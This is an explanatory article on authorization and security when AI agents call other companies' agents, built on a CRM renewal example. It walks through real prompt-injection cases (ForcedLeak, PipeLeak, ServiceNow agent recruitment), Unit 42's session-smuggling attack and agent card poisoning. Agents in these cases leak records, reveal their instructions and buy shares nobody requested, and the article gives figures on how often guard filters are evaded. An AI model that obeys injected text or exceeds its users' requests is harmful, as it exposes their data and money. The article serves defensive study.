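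Hardt's AAuth protocol would replace much of this arrangement. Every agent has its own key and signs every request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. For calls between companies, Dana's side would run a "person server", which identifies her and handles her approvals, and the distributor would run an "access server", which guards its data. The two servers communicate with each other, and the assistant receives a token without registering at the distributor. Either company could adopt the protocol first, but the full arrangement needs servers on both sides. The draft listed no working group in June 2026 and expires on 19 December unless Hardt renews it.

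### When the called agent stops for permission

A called agent may find halfway through a task that it lacks permission for the next step. A2A has a task state for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Suppose the distributor shows its partners customer names but requires approval before releasing contract dates. Its agent pauses the task and reports that reading the dates needs approval, which the assistant must then get. If the assistant is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task too, passing the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

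A2A doesn't define what the permission covers, when it ends or how it can be withdrawn. AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification that leaves these details, and the permission's format, to the agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension. Suppose a manager approves the request at 10:00. The protocol doesn't settle whether that covers the five customers on Dana's list or everyone in the north. If Dana asks at 10:20 which of those contracts are worth more than $50,000, the agent may not assume that the earlier approval covers the new message, even within the same task, unless one of those three sources provides for it.

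There is a case for this deliberate gap, since a hospital and a parts supplier need different rules, and OAuth servers can already expire and revoke tokens. But it leaves every pair of companies to work out these questions, and an assistant that calls 20 partners may meet 20 sets of rules with no standard way to tell them apart. AGNTCY wants a common format that ties a permission to one agent, one task ID, a list of actions and resources, and a short lifetime. When the project described the idea, none of its products issued such a permission.

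How much the approver knows also matters. Dana remembers what she asked, so she can judge whether reading contract dates makes sense. The server that issues the credential may have no record that she was involved. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that A2A reveals neither the person who started a chain of requests nor the agents in between. An agent in the middle could also keep a credential it was supposed to pass on and reuse it. Formal models that included A2A's existing protections each failed until the researchers added their fix. For the missing identity, the fix is a signed token that carries the originator and the chain, as token exchange can.

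Dana may have left her desk by the time the agent asks for her approval. Another OpenID standard lets the agent send its request to the identity provider, which asks her on her phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents working on their own, and South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. They propose writing fixed rules for common requests and asking a person only about unusual or sensitive ones.

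### Narrowing at each step

Under most proposals for passing authority from agent to agent, no agent may hold more authority than the one that gave it the task. Security researchers call this attenuation. If G₀ is the set of permissions Dana has, and G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the sets held by each program after her, then G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ G₃. A program that requests a set of permissions R receives only those its predecessor already had, so Gₙ₊₁ = Gₙ ∩ R.

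In her own company's org, with the figures from earlier sections, the chain could run as follows:

| Holder | Asks for | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | (her own permissions) | Read and edit 1,200 accounts |
| Her assistant | Read all 40,000 accounts | Read 1,200 accounts |
| Renewals agent | Read accounts with contracts that end within 90 days | Read about 300 accounts |
| Support agent that it consults | Read and edit 1,200 accounts | Read about 300 accounts |

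The support agent gets less than it asked for in both respects. But the 90-day limit is only one interpretation of "may not renew", and narrowing doesn't determine which agent should interpret the phrase.

#### Three ways to enforce it

An authorization server can narrow the permission at each token exchange. This is the simplest method inside one company, but every agent has to contact a server that everyone trusts.

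*AIP* (2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent adds a signed block to a token to narrow the next agent's permissions. The service at the end checks the whole chain. In a test of six kinds of attack with 100 attempts each, the protocol's tokens rejected all 600, while a setup with no signatures rejected none. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, including attempts to widen a scope, reuse an expired token or forge one. They missed chains that were longer than allowed and hand-offs that left no explanation for an auditor.

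The 600 attempts are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the protocol's designers chose the attacks, and repeating a check 100 times adds little when it gives the same result each time. The comparison with ordinary tokens is more useful to a company. A plain signature already prevents an agent from widening its own scope, so in this test the new format's benefits are limits on the length of the chain and better records.

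*InterSAGE* (2026) criticises the design for making every service run a rule engine to read the chained tokens. Its own protocol signs the limits into the agent's credential at the start and calculates each narrower permission as an intersection of sets, as in the formula above.

The third method looks up permissions in a graph instead of storing them in the token. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a graph of people, agents, delegations and resources, which a central engine checks each time an agent requests a resource. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, an agent gets access only if a chain of delegation leads back to a person who may open the same resource and the agent is working in a matching context, such as the right project. Withdrawing a delegation takes effect at the next check, whereas a token may remain valid until it expires.

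They measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 stored relationships. Even in the largest case, half of all checks finished in under 7 milliseconds, but a few slow ones raised the average to as much as 2.2 times what it was without the agent rules. They didn't test the system against attackers. The system also assumes one central trust domain. Dana's company could use it across its own systems, but the distributor would have to let her company's engine, or a shared one, decide who may read the distributor's data.

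*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the partner case because it experiments with A2A itself. It distinguishes between checking that a request comes from a known agent and checking that the authority the agent claims to have inherited is real. Based on its results, it argues for proof of where a delegation began and for explicitly narrowing the delegated authority at each step. The experiments used a workflow with a fixed number of steps and did not cover agents that discover each other while working or tokens that several callers reuse at once.

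#### Limits on narrowing

A service can enforce narrowing only if it can tell which of two permissions is smaller. Suppose Dana's company uses the scope `accounts.read` and the distributor uses `partner.view`. A computer can't tell from the names whether either scope contains the other. Otsuka and colleagues list this lack of a shared vocabulary among the main reasons no production-ready standard covers chains of several agents.

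South and colleagues propose that the called agent translate plain-language limits into precise permissions. In their example, a project agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in plain language what it is allowed to see. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to one dataset and two named columns, and the user or the project agent approves it before the work starts. In Dana's case, the distributor's agent would answer "read account name and contract end date, billing address in the north, contracts ending within 90 days". That would give her company a fair check on both the agent's understanding of the question and its access. But the distributor would still have to enforce the terms it had proposed. South and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the other party, and they left it to future work to test how reliably a language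 model makes such translations.

Narrowing permissions also doesn't control totals, as the simulated service agents with their separate compensation limits showed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that two agents can each hold the same narrow permission even though only one of them may use what is left. An AIP token can include a spending limit, but the limit applies to that token and isn't a running balance. Someone has to keep the running total in one place, as a bank does when two people hold cards for one account.

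### What "read CRM" leaves out

If the assistant holds a token with `accounts.read` for Dana's 1,200 accounts, the called agent can use it to find customers who may not renew. It can also rank customers by size, collect their phone numbers, or look up an account that an executive is curious about. The token permits all four because each only reads accounts that Dana may open. According to Surapani and colleagues, a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the task's purpose, which documents matter to it, who may receive the result, how many times the agent may use the access, or when the task is over.

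Even a short expiry time is only a rough substitute for the last of these. If the renewals agent finishes in 40 seconds, the five-minute token in the example remains valid for 260 seconds longer than needed. If the task takes ten minutes, the token expires halfway through.

Some of the missing details are easy to add with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a token carry structured fields instead of a single label. AGNTCY shows how a token could name one action, one resource and the ID of one A2A task. Dana's token could let an agent read only the names and end dates of northern contracts, and only for this task, so the agent couldn't use it to collect phone numbers.

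But it could still use the contract dates for something else, because the purpose of Dana's question concerns what happens after the agent has read the data. She wants the list to call those customers, while someone else might use it to decide which regional manager to dismiss. AGNTCY concedes that the objective behind a request is free-form text that helps a person decide whether to approve the request, and that no server can check a later call against that text.

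Hardt tries to preserve the objective with what the draft calls a "mission", the agent's description of what it intends to do. The user reviews and approves this text, and the agent can't alter it afterwards. When the agent later asks for access, the person server passes the mission and the history of earlier requests to the person or AI system that decides. This gives the decision-maker more information than a scope does, but the decision-maker must judge whether a request fits a paragraph of ordinary language, the same kind of judgement that produced two different lists for Dana. For that reason, South and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on resources first and treating plain-language instructions as additional guidance. An agent that misunderstands the purpose can then misuse only the records the task required.

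### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies used Drift, a chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, to talk to visitors on their websites. Many had connected it to their Salesforce orgs, so Drift's systems held OAuth tokens for those orgs. In August 2025 Google's threat intelligence team reported that intruders had used such tokens to export data from many companies' orgs for at least ten days, starting around 8 August. The intruders then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

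The failure was in safeguarding the tokens after customers had granted them to Drift. The tokens Salesforce received were genuine, and because they were bearer tokens, they worked for the thieves just as they had for Drift. The `sub` and `act` claims wouldn't have exposed the intruders, because the tokens would still have named Drift as the actor.

Tokens bound to a key might have stopped the intruders, provided that Drift kept the key out of their reach. Narrow scopes would have reduced what they could take. A chat tool that creates sales leads has little need to read old support cases, where people tend to paste passwords when they ask for help.

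A company that lets an outside assistant reach its Salesforce org relies on the assistant's vendor in the same way. The distributor also relies on Dana's company to protect any token the distributor issues to her assistant, and can do little to check how the company does so.

### The ServiceNow impersonation flaw

In January 2026 the security firm AppOmni described a flaw in the ServiceNow interface that connects outside chat programs to its virtual agents. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee without a password or second login check. If the employee was an administrator, the outsider could direct ServiceNow's AI agents to make changes with an administrator's permissions. ServiceNow fixed the flaw in October 2025 for most of the customers it hosts.

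Two checks failed here before any agent began to work. ServiceNow has to identify the outside program that is calling, but the program's credential was a secret that was the same for every customer, so having it proved very little. ServiceNow also has to match the person in the outside chat to one of its own users, and it did so by email address alone.

After that, every permission check could have worked as intended. In most of the cases in earlier sections, it is safer to run an agent with the permissions of the person who asked. Here, that setting let an impostor do everything the victim could, because ServiceNow had accepted the impostor as the victim. A signed statement from the company's identity provider would have shown that the employee had logged in, whereas an email address is known to everyone who has ever received a message from the employee.

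## How hostile text passes from one agent to the other

The ServiceNow impersonation flaw required an outsider to pass for an employee, but an outsider who can get a paragraph of text in front of an AI agent may not need to. A language model receives its builders' instructions, the user's question and the records it has looked up as one run of text, and it sometimes obeys instructions in a record that it should treat only as data. This is called prompt injection.

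Databases can reliably avoid the same problem. A program can send a query and the value "North" separately, and the database will only compare that value with the region field, even if someone has typed a command in its place. Language models have no equivalent. Builders can mark off the records and tell the model to treat them as data, but they can't force the model to comply.

Hostile text can enter Dana's request from either side. One of the distributor's customers might write a complaint that contains an instruction to any AI agent that reads it. The distributor's agent may obey the instruction when it searches the complaints to answer Dana. If it copies the instruction into its reply, Dana's assistant reads it too, and that assistant may also have access to her email and her company's own customer records. The text can also start on Dana's side, if her assistant reads a hostile email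 and repeats its instructions in the request. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) lists that pattern among four common failures that Salesforce's researchers found in a year of studying conversations between agents.

### Web forms that reach the called agent

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and turns each submission into a lead, the record of a possible customer. In 2025 the security firm Noma found that an outsider could hide instructions in the form's description field. An Agentforce agent that processed the lead could follow those instructions, collect other customer data and send it to an outside web address. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on, and it scored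 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to three weaknesses: Agentforce did too little to check the text it gave the model, the model complied too readily, and the attack got around the list of web addresses that a page may contact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that Salesforce had to re-secure an expired domain that attackers could have exploited.

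Salesforce began enforcing lists of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, six weeks after the report. This blocks one way for data to leave the org, but an agent may still obey hostile text. Noma used the flaw only in a demonstration, and it is unclear whether anyone else used it, because Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether it had led to abuse or disclosure.

In April 2026 researchers showed PipeLeak, a second attack through a public lead form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits the discovery to Capsule Security. The agent sent lead data out by email, a route that a list of trusted web addresses doesn't obviously cover. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says that Salesforce has patched the flaw and that Microsoft has patched a similar one in Copilot Studio,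 its product for building agents. In Microsoft's case, the hostile text came in through a SharePoint form, and the agent could send customer data to the attacker's address. A news report that longform.social reposted says the data got out even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged suspicious behaviour.

An outside agent with access to Salesforce can also leak data. In August 2025, security researchers got a customer service agent built on Copilot Studio to give out complete Salesforce records (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). Microsoft patched that problem too.

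How much Dana's question exposes the model to hostile text depends on which fields the called agent reads. "May not renew" has two reasonable interpretations. If the agent takes it as a question about contracts, it compares dates and a checkbox, neither of which can hold a sentence. If it looks for unhappy customers, it will probably read the text of their support cases, much of which the customers wrote.

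### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported another AppOmni finding on ServiceNow, about agents that ask each other for help. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, used two of ServiceNow's standard agents, one that sorts incident tickets and one that can read, create and update many kinds of record.

Costello created a user account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to put instructions in a new ticket. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, that agent found the second agent and got it to copy a restricted ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout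 the tests.

The recruitment depended on default settings. The available language models supported it, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and teammates could discover each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that these defaults were intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello called the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells software that monitors agents for such behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

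Agentforce builders choose which agents to connect, so the same recruitment shouldn't happen there by default. But if a builder had connected the agents, Salesforce's limit of one level of delegation wouldn't stop this attack, because the attack needs only one hand-off.

### Replies that steer the calling agent

In these cases, honest agents handled hostile records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a hostile agent in an attack it calls agent session smuggling. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the attack on 3 November 2025.

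Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and trade shares. When the user asked for market news, the assistant passed the question over A2A to a malicious research agent, which sent a string of other messages before answering normally. In one test, these messages looked like harmless requests for clarification, and the assistant gradually gave away its instructions, its list of tools and the user's whole conversation. In the other, they led the assistant to buy ten shares that the user had never asked for. Unit 42 saw the extra messages in a developer's view, but an ordinary chat window would probably show only the final answer.

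Unit 42 attributes the problem to the trust agents place in each other during a long exchange, not to a flaw in A2A, so vendors had nothing to patch. Both tests were demonstrations, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use.

This attack is hard for Dana to avoid because it uses a feature she needs. A2A lets the distributor's agent ask what "northern" means, and the agent could then ask which other suppliers those customers use. Her assistant might look that up in her company's org and answer without breaking any rule, because Dana is allowed to read those accounts and her company has told the assistant to work with this partner.

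Unit 42 says the attack could work over any protocol that keeps track of earlier messages in a conversation. It considers MCP less exposed because MCP servers usually run fixed code and don't keep a history of earlier calls. That fairly describes a tool that looks up contract dates, but it is less true of an Agentforce agent that a company has published as an MCP tool, because a language model writes the agent's replies. A reply that ends in a question can lead the assistant to call the tool again with more information.

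The calling agent's model may read hostile text before the agent sends a question. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a malicious agent puts instructions in its Agent Card, and the calling agent's model reads them while choosing where to send work. A signature on the card doesn't prevent this, because the malicious agent's owner can sign it.

### Why correct permissions don't stop it

Every step in the ServiceNow demonstration was permitted. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, which allowed them to read the restricted ticket and update the attacker's. ServiceNow has no permission that controls whether information from one ticket can be passed to the author of another.

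Running the agents with the permissions of the person who asked helped the attacker here. The attack can expose anything that person may read and the attacker may not. A stranger who fills in a web form has no access of their own, but could reach Dana's 1,200 accounts if she asks the question, and all 40,000 if an administrator does. The attacker only has to leave the text where someone with more access will eventually point an agent at it. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the agent misuses a user's authority instead of its own.

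In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) illustrate the gap with an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a particular person. The assistant may have to read the records, send them to an outside service for processing, share a draft with a reviewing agent and deliver the result. Each step crosses a boundary and needs its own decision, because permission to open a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it.

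They also distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorise one. A company directory can tell the assistant which address belongs to the approved recipient. A document the assistant reads along the way can supply facts for the report, but it can't approve another recipient. A language model doesn't reliably keep the two roles apart, so other software has to track where each piece of text came from and what it may affect. Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that do this by labelling data. These systems' guarantees depend on accurate labels and good rules for when labelled data may leave. In Dana's case, the distributor's labels would also have to stay attached to the data when it reaches her assistant.

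Narrow permissions still limit the damage. Brian Soby, AppOmni's chief technology officer, says in IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce’s data privacy* that if an Agentforce agent can do something, "it's because the customer gave them the ability to do it". An agent that can't update records can't copy one ticket into another, and one without an email action can't email lead data to a stranger.

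They help least with the assistant that asks the partner's agent. A leak requires hostile text, private data and a way to send that data out. The assistant reads text from another company, has access to Dana's accounts, and can send data out through the conversation. Removing any one of these would make it less useful, but the company can still limit what the assistant may put in its messages.

### How often the attacks work

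The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Few independent studies have measured attacks between agents, and those are small. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether prompts could make a lead agent and its sub-agents, connected over A2A, reveal sensitive information. Two prompts each failed in all five trials. Sending the first prompt up to 15 times in a row worked in three of five trials.

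So few failed trials are weak evidence of safety. A prompt that worked 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20. A prompt with a 6% chance of working would fail five single trials in a row about 73% of the time, but at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time, which is the result of the repeated trial. The same small weakness could therefore explain both results. An attacker with an automated agent can make 15 attempts, and a company that tested its own agents with one attempt per prompt would probably have passed them.

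The same experiments included a group chat between agents, where attacks succeeded 0% to 40% of the time, depending on the prompt and the setup. In one case, an agent revealed the secret but the other two didn't repeat it, so hostile text doesn't always spread.

Newer models haven't solved the problem, at least according to PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on models doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks. Its tests cover agents working with documents and tools, so they don't measure what happens when one agent writes to another.

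### What A2X Guard catches

On 3 December 2026 Salesforce's AI research group described A2X Guard, a filter that sits in a company's gateway and checks conversations between the company's systems and outside agents. The filter's model reads each incoming message along with any associated tool calls, the conversation so far and the company's policies, which are written in ordinary English. It then scores the message for 17 risks, including leaks of sensitive data, departures from company rules, untruthful statements, straying from the task and attacks. The gateway passes the message, holds it for a person to review or blocks it, depending on thresholds the company sets.

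The filter reads the whole conversation because an attacker can spread a request over several harmless messages, for example by claiming a manager's approval and then widening the request a little at a time. The company can change a rule, such as the largest refund that needs no approval, by editing the policy text, without retraining the model.

Joseph and colleagues tested it on 391 conversations that the model had not seen, containing 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations. They gave the same conversations and rules to GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model.

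| Measure | A2X Guard | GPT-6 Luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75% | 79% |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 2.3% | About 33% |
| Time per message | 68 ms (medium version) or 43 ms (small) | About 800 ms |

The low rate of false alarms is the best result here, because staff would soon turn off a filter that stopped a third of harmless messages. But A2X Guard missed a quarter of the violations, or about 400. If an attacker could retry after each block, and each attempt had an independent 25% chance of getting past, at least one of five attempts would succeed 76% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. Identical text would probably get the same verdict each time, but an attacker who changed the wording after each block might do better than 76%.

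Even a 2.3% false alarm rate leaves reviewers with a lot of work when attacks are rare. Suppose 100,000 messages reach a gateway and 100 of them are attacks. At these rates, the filter would catch 75 attacks and flag about 2,300 harmless messages, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

Salesforce also compared overall F1 scores. A2X Guard scored 73.5, two commercial services scored 66.9 and 39.5, and none of four open guard models scored above 16. One of the four, Llama Guard 4, raised 18,389 false alarms. That is more than three times the number of messages, so the count must be per risk. The 2.3% is per message, so the two figures shouldn't be combined in one calculation.

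These results can't be applied to Dana's question. The test conversations came from retail, travel, finance and insurance, and the filter is meant to protect a business when a customer's personal agent contacts it. A sales manager's question about renewals is a different kind of request and can go wrong in different ways. The 75% figure also covers all violations, including broken refund rules, so it isn't a detection rate for injected instructions. Salesforce built both the filter and the benchmark.

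At the distributor, A2X Guard would examine what Dana's assistant sends. As described, it wouldn't screen a hostile complaint already in the distributor's org when the distributor's agent reads it, because the complaint doesn't arrive as a message from a visiting agent. It also wouldn't protect Dana's assistant from the reply, so Dana's company would need its own check for that.

### Other filters

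Salesforce also describes an older defence, a model in its Trust Layer (the set of checks around its language models) that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be an injection. Its developers attacked the model with an automated tool and used the weaknesses they found to improve the next version. Yet Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, says that web forms, customer emails and the output of MCP servers reach an Agentforce agent's model "without dedicated prompt injection detection". Both accounts could be true if the detector screens what users type but not what the agent looks up. A company that relies on the detector should ask Salesforce which text it covers.

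MuleSoft's gateway can check an agent's reply with a policy that sends both A2A requests and responses to Amazon's Bedrock guardrails. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes checks for content safety, personal data and whether the context supports the response. A polite instruction hidden in a list of customers might trigger none of these. If an administrator turns on the policy's fail-open setting, the gateway lets traffic through unchecked when Amazon's service is down.

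High scores on one developer's test are weak evidence of how a guard model will handle another's traffic. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) covers a family of four open guard models with F1 scores above 94% on three multilingual test sets. They take 45 to 57 milliseconds per sample, about the same as A2X Guard. But these figures, like Salesforce's 73.5 for A2X Guard, come from the developers' own benchmarks. Nobody has published a comparison of these models and A2X Guard on the same messages, so the 20-point gap can't show which is better.

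A guard is also a language model that reads hostile text, so an attacker can try to steer it too. SingGuard's models were trained with tags around outside text to prevent this.

Researchers increasingly give the guard the whole conversation, as Salesforce did. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), most safety tests still score one message at a time. The paper proposes tracking how far a conversation has drifted, how much an agent has already disclosed and whether its refusals are getting weaker. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a guardian that reads each agent's full history before scoring its next message. *PolicyGuard* (2026) goes further by telling the agent which step it has missed, such as a check it should have made before a refund. It made agents more consistent, or better at refusing, on a standard set of customer service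 tasks. Those tasks measure whether an agent keeps to company policy with a difficult customer, which is related to injection but easier to define.

### Confirmation by a person

Unit 42 considers a person's approval the most effective defence against session smuggling, as long as the request appears somewhere the model can't write to, such as a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification. Otherwise the model could describe a share purchase as a routine step. For ServiceNow, Costello similarly advises making tools that change records or send emails wait for the user's approval, and putting harmless agents in a different team from powerful ones. According to Adversa AI, a custom action in Agentforce can send an email or call an outside system without asking unless the person who sets it up turns on confirmation.

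Approval works well for purchases and deletions, which are rare enough for someone to read each request. It works less well for Dana's question, because the harm would come from an ordinary sentence in the assistant's answer to the distributor's agent. If she had to approve every sentence, she would lose most of the benefit of having an assistant.

Unit 42's other suggestion for such cases is context grounding. The calling agent's software records the user's original request and compares each later message from the other agent with it. If the conversation moves too far from the request, the software ends the session. This should catch a research agent that starts to discuss share purchases. It would be much less likely to catch a question from the distributor's agent about which other suppliers Dana's northern customers use, because that question is about the same customers and sounds like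 part of the work.

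## What the calling organisation can limit, test and record

Dana's company can't change how the distributor's agent works, but it can decide which requests leave its own network. Companies usually do this with a gateway, a server that all agent traffic is meant to pass through. Salesforce calls a gateway essential for A2A traffic in both directions and gives MuleSoft's Omni Gateway as an example. A gateway can check only the traffic that reaches it, so the company also has to block its agents from contacting outside addresses directly.

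### Dana's question at the gateway

#### The approved list

The gateway first checks the destination against a list of agents the company has approved. If the distributor's agent isn't on the list, the gateway returns an error to the assistant and doesn't send the question. The gateway can enforce this without the distributor's help.

According to MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Agent Policies*, the gateway can also rewrite the address in an Agent Card so that callers send messages to the gateway. The card's signature covers that address, so an assistant that checks the signature after the change would reject the card. The company has to verify the distributor's signature before the gateway rewrites the address, and the assistant then has to trust the gateway.

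Approval applies to the whole agent, because an A2A message doesn't name an operation. Approval also doesn't prevent the distributor's agent from passing the question to another firm. If the company removes the agent from the approved list, new requests stop at once, but the distributor still has everything the assistant already sent.

In the company's own org, administrators can cut off an assistant by revoking its tokens. Salesforce says these last a year by default and recommends a shorter lifetime in production. Since August 2026, according to MuleSoft's *Agent Fabric Release Notes*, a company can also block a rogue agent's requests to the company's language models. This control works on Dana's assistant if its model calls go through the company's gateway. The distributor's agent gets its model elsewhere, so Dana's company can't stop it this way.

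#### Personal data in the outgoing text

Next, the gateway searches the text for personal data. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Detector Policy* looks for email addresses, credit card numbers, US Social Security numbers and US phone numbers. The company can add its own patterns, such as the format of its employee numbers. Patterns only match details with a fixed format. If the distributor's agent asks which customer worries Dana most, and her assistant answers, "Birch Dental. Their manager, Maria Lopez, is ill, and her deputy wants to cancel," the policy does not detect Lopez's name or her illness.

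An administrator chooses what the filter does when it finds personal data in a message. "Reject" blocks the message. "Log" lets it through and writes the personal data to the gateway's log. "Log and mask" also lets it through, but hides the data only in the log. The default is "Log", so a company that installs the filter without changing this setting still sends the data to its partner and keeps an extra copy. Even when the filter rejects a message, the error message can include the matched value, and the assistant may store it.

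None of these settings removes a detail from a message and sends the rest. The company would have to do that in the assistant's own software or write a custom gateway policy. The filter also skips files and structured data, so an email address that it would catch in a sentence passes in a JSON field. It doesn't scan replies. MuleSoft's filter for the older A2A version 0.3 does scan them, but it can only log what it finds there.

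Removing details also makes answers worse. Salesforce used to replace personal data with realistic substitutes before sending text to an outside language model, but it turned this masking off for Agentforce. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking slowed the agents down and that many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent that has to list accounts similar to a given one needs that account's real details. Salesforce's training unit *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* also describes masking as disabled for agents.

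Dana's original question contains no personal data, so a filter would remove nothing she needs. But "Will Birch Dental renew?" can't be answered without the customer's name. A sensible rule would pass customer names to a partner that already serves those customers, and remove contact details and remarks about individuals.

#### Rate limits

The gateway can count messages from each user or assistant and refuse any above a limit. MuleSoft also offers an A2A limit based on tokens, which here means the fragments of text that a language model processes.

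Neither kind of limit counts customer records. Suppose the company allows each user 20 messages an hour, and the agent lists up to 50 accounts in a reply. Someone using Dana's login could collect all 1,200 of her accounts with 24 messages, early in the second hour. With a cap of ten accounts per reply, they would need 120 messages and at least five hours. The gateway can apply that cap only if it can count the accounts in a reply, which is difficult when the reply is a paragraph.

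One message may also lead the called agent to run dozens of queries. Only the organisation that runs the agent can limit those.

#### The format of the result

The assistant can ask for JSON, and the distributor's agent may still return prose. Dana's company can respond by refusing any reply that doesn't fit a format it has agreed with the distributor, such as this one:

```json
{
  "condition": "CONTRACT_ENDS_90_DAYS",
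  "accounts": [
    {"id": "D-1041", "contractEnd": "2027-01-15"}
  ]
}
```

The check would reject a reply with more than ten accounts, an extra field such as margin, or an ID in the wrong format. If `condition` must be one of a short list of codes, the reply also has very little room for hostile instructions. The distributor would have to agree to this reply format, or its agent's replies would fail the check.

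MuleSoft's ready-made schema check verifies only that requests follow the A2A specification, so the company would need a custom policy or a check in the assistant's code for this. MuleSoft also has a policy that uses a language model to score the quality and completeness of finished tasks. In the CRM benchmark by Banerjee and colleagues, a grader that saw only the visible conversation overstated success, so a good score is weak evidence that the list is right.

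If the format check rejects a reply, Dana and her assistant don't see the data, but the distributor's agent has already disclosed it to her company.

#### Approval before changes

Approval matters if Dana asks for a change, such as a 10% discount for every northern account that might not renew. An MCP call to `update_account` includes the tool's name and the account, so the company can hold the call until a person approves it. With A2A, the gateway could hold only Dana's sentence, and the approver would be agreeing to a discount for whichever accounts the agent picks.

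A useful approval comes after the agent has picked the accounts and before it changes them, so the called agent has to ask for it. Dana's company can turn on confirmation for the action in its own org, but only the distributor can turn it on in the distributor's org.

A2A can pause the task to send the question back to Dana, but every program along the way has to handle the pause properly. Until a fix on 4 November 2026, MuleSoft's agent networks could stop responding when a subagent asked the user for more information after an earlier step had reported that work was under way. A company that relies on such approvals should test them with a real pause.

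Builders can also add hints to MCP tools, for instance to mark a deletion as destructive so that the assistant asks first. Salesforce warns that assistants don't have to support these hints, so some may ignore them.

The most reliable protection is to call an agent that has no permission to change anything. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* recommends its read-only server, `platform/sobject-reads`, for questions and reports, and that is enough for Dana's renewal question. In the partner-org case, the distributor would have to make its account for Dana's company read-only.

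| Check | What the company's gateway can enforce | What depends on the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Approved agents | Which agents receive requests | Whether an approved agent passes the request on |
| Personal data | Blocking text that matches a pattern | What happens to the text after it arrives |
| Rate limits | The number and size of messages | The number of queries behind each reply |
| Result format | Refusing a reply that doesn't fit | Whether the agent uses the format, and whether its contents are correct |
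| Approval of changes | Holding a named tool call or a whole message | Asking after the agent picks the records and before it changes them |

### A named tool in place of a sentence

A company can close several of these gaps by giving its assistant a narrow named tool. In Salesforce, an administrator can write a SOQL query once and publish it as a Named Query. The contract query from earlier could become `find_expiring_accounts`, with the region as its input. The assistant could then supply "North" and get rows back, but it couldn't add complaints, margins or a different condition. Salesforce recommends Named Queries when an agent should reach only a specific subset of the data. For rules that permissions can't express, it suggests custom tools built with Apex or flows.

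The gateway can also apply more controls to a named tool. One MuleSoft policy for MCP allows or blocks individual tools, and another decides access by facts about the user, such as an IP address or a claim in the token. The company could give regional managers `find_expiring_accounts` without giving them a tool that exports every contract. MuleSoft lists no equivalent of either policy for A2A. An MCP tool can also publish its output format, so the company doesn't have to negotiate a format for each answer.

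Salesforce Time's *How Named Query API Simplifies Data Access for Agents and Apps* (2026) explains that before editing a Named Query, an administrator has to make sure that no agent action uses it and then deactivate it. This is inconvenient, but it makes it hard for anyone to change the definition of "expiring" unnoticed. According to Salesforce's *Named Query APIs for SOQL Queries*, using these queries as actions inside an Agentforce agent is a beta feature.

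The tool returns only a name and a date, so it is less flexible than a free-form agent. Suppose Dana asks which northern customers sound unhappy. No date or checkbox records this, so something has to read the complaints and judge their tone. A free-form agent could also notice that a customer's contract ends soon, read their latest case, and explain that the customer's new director prefers a competitor.

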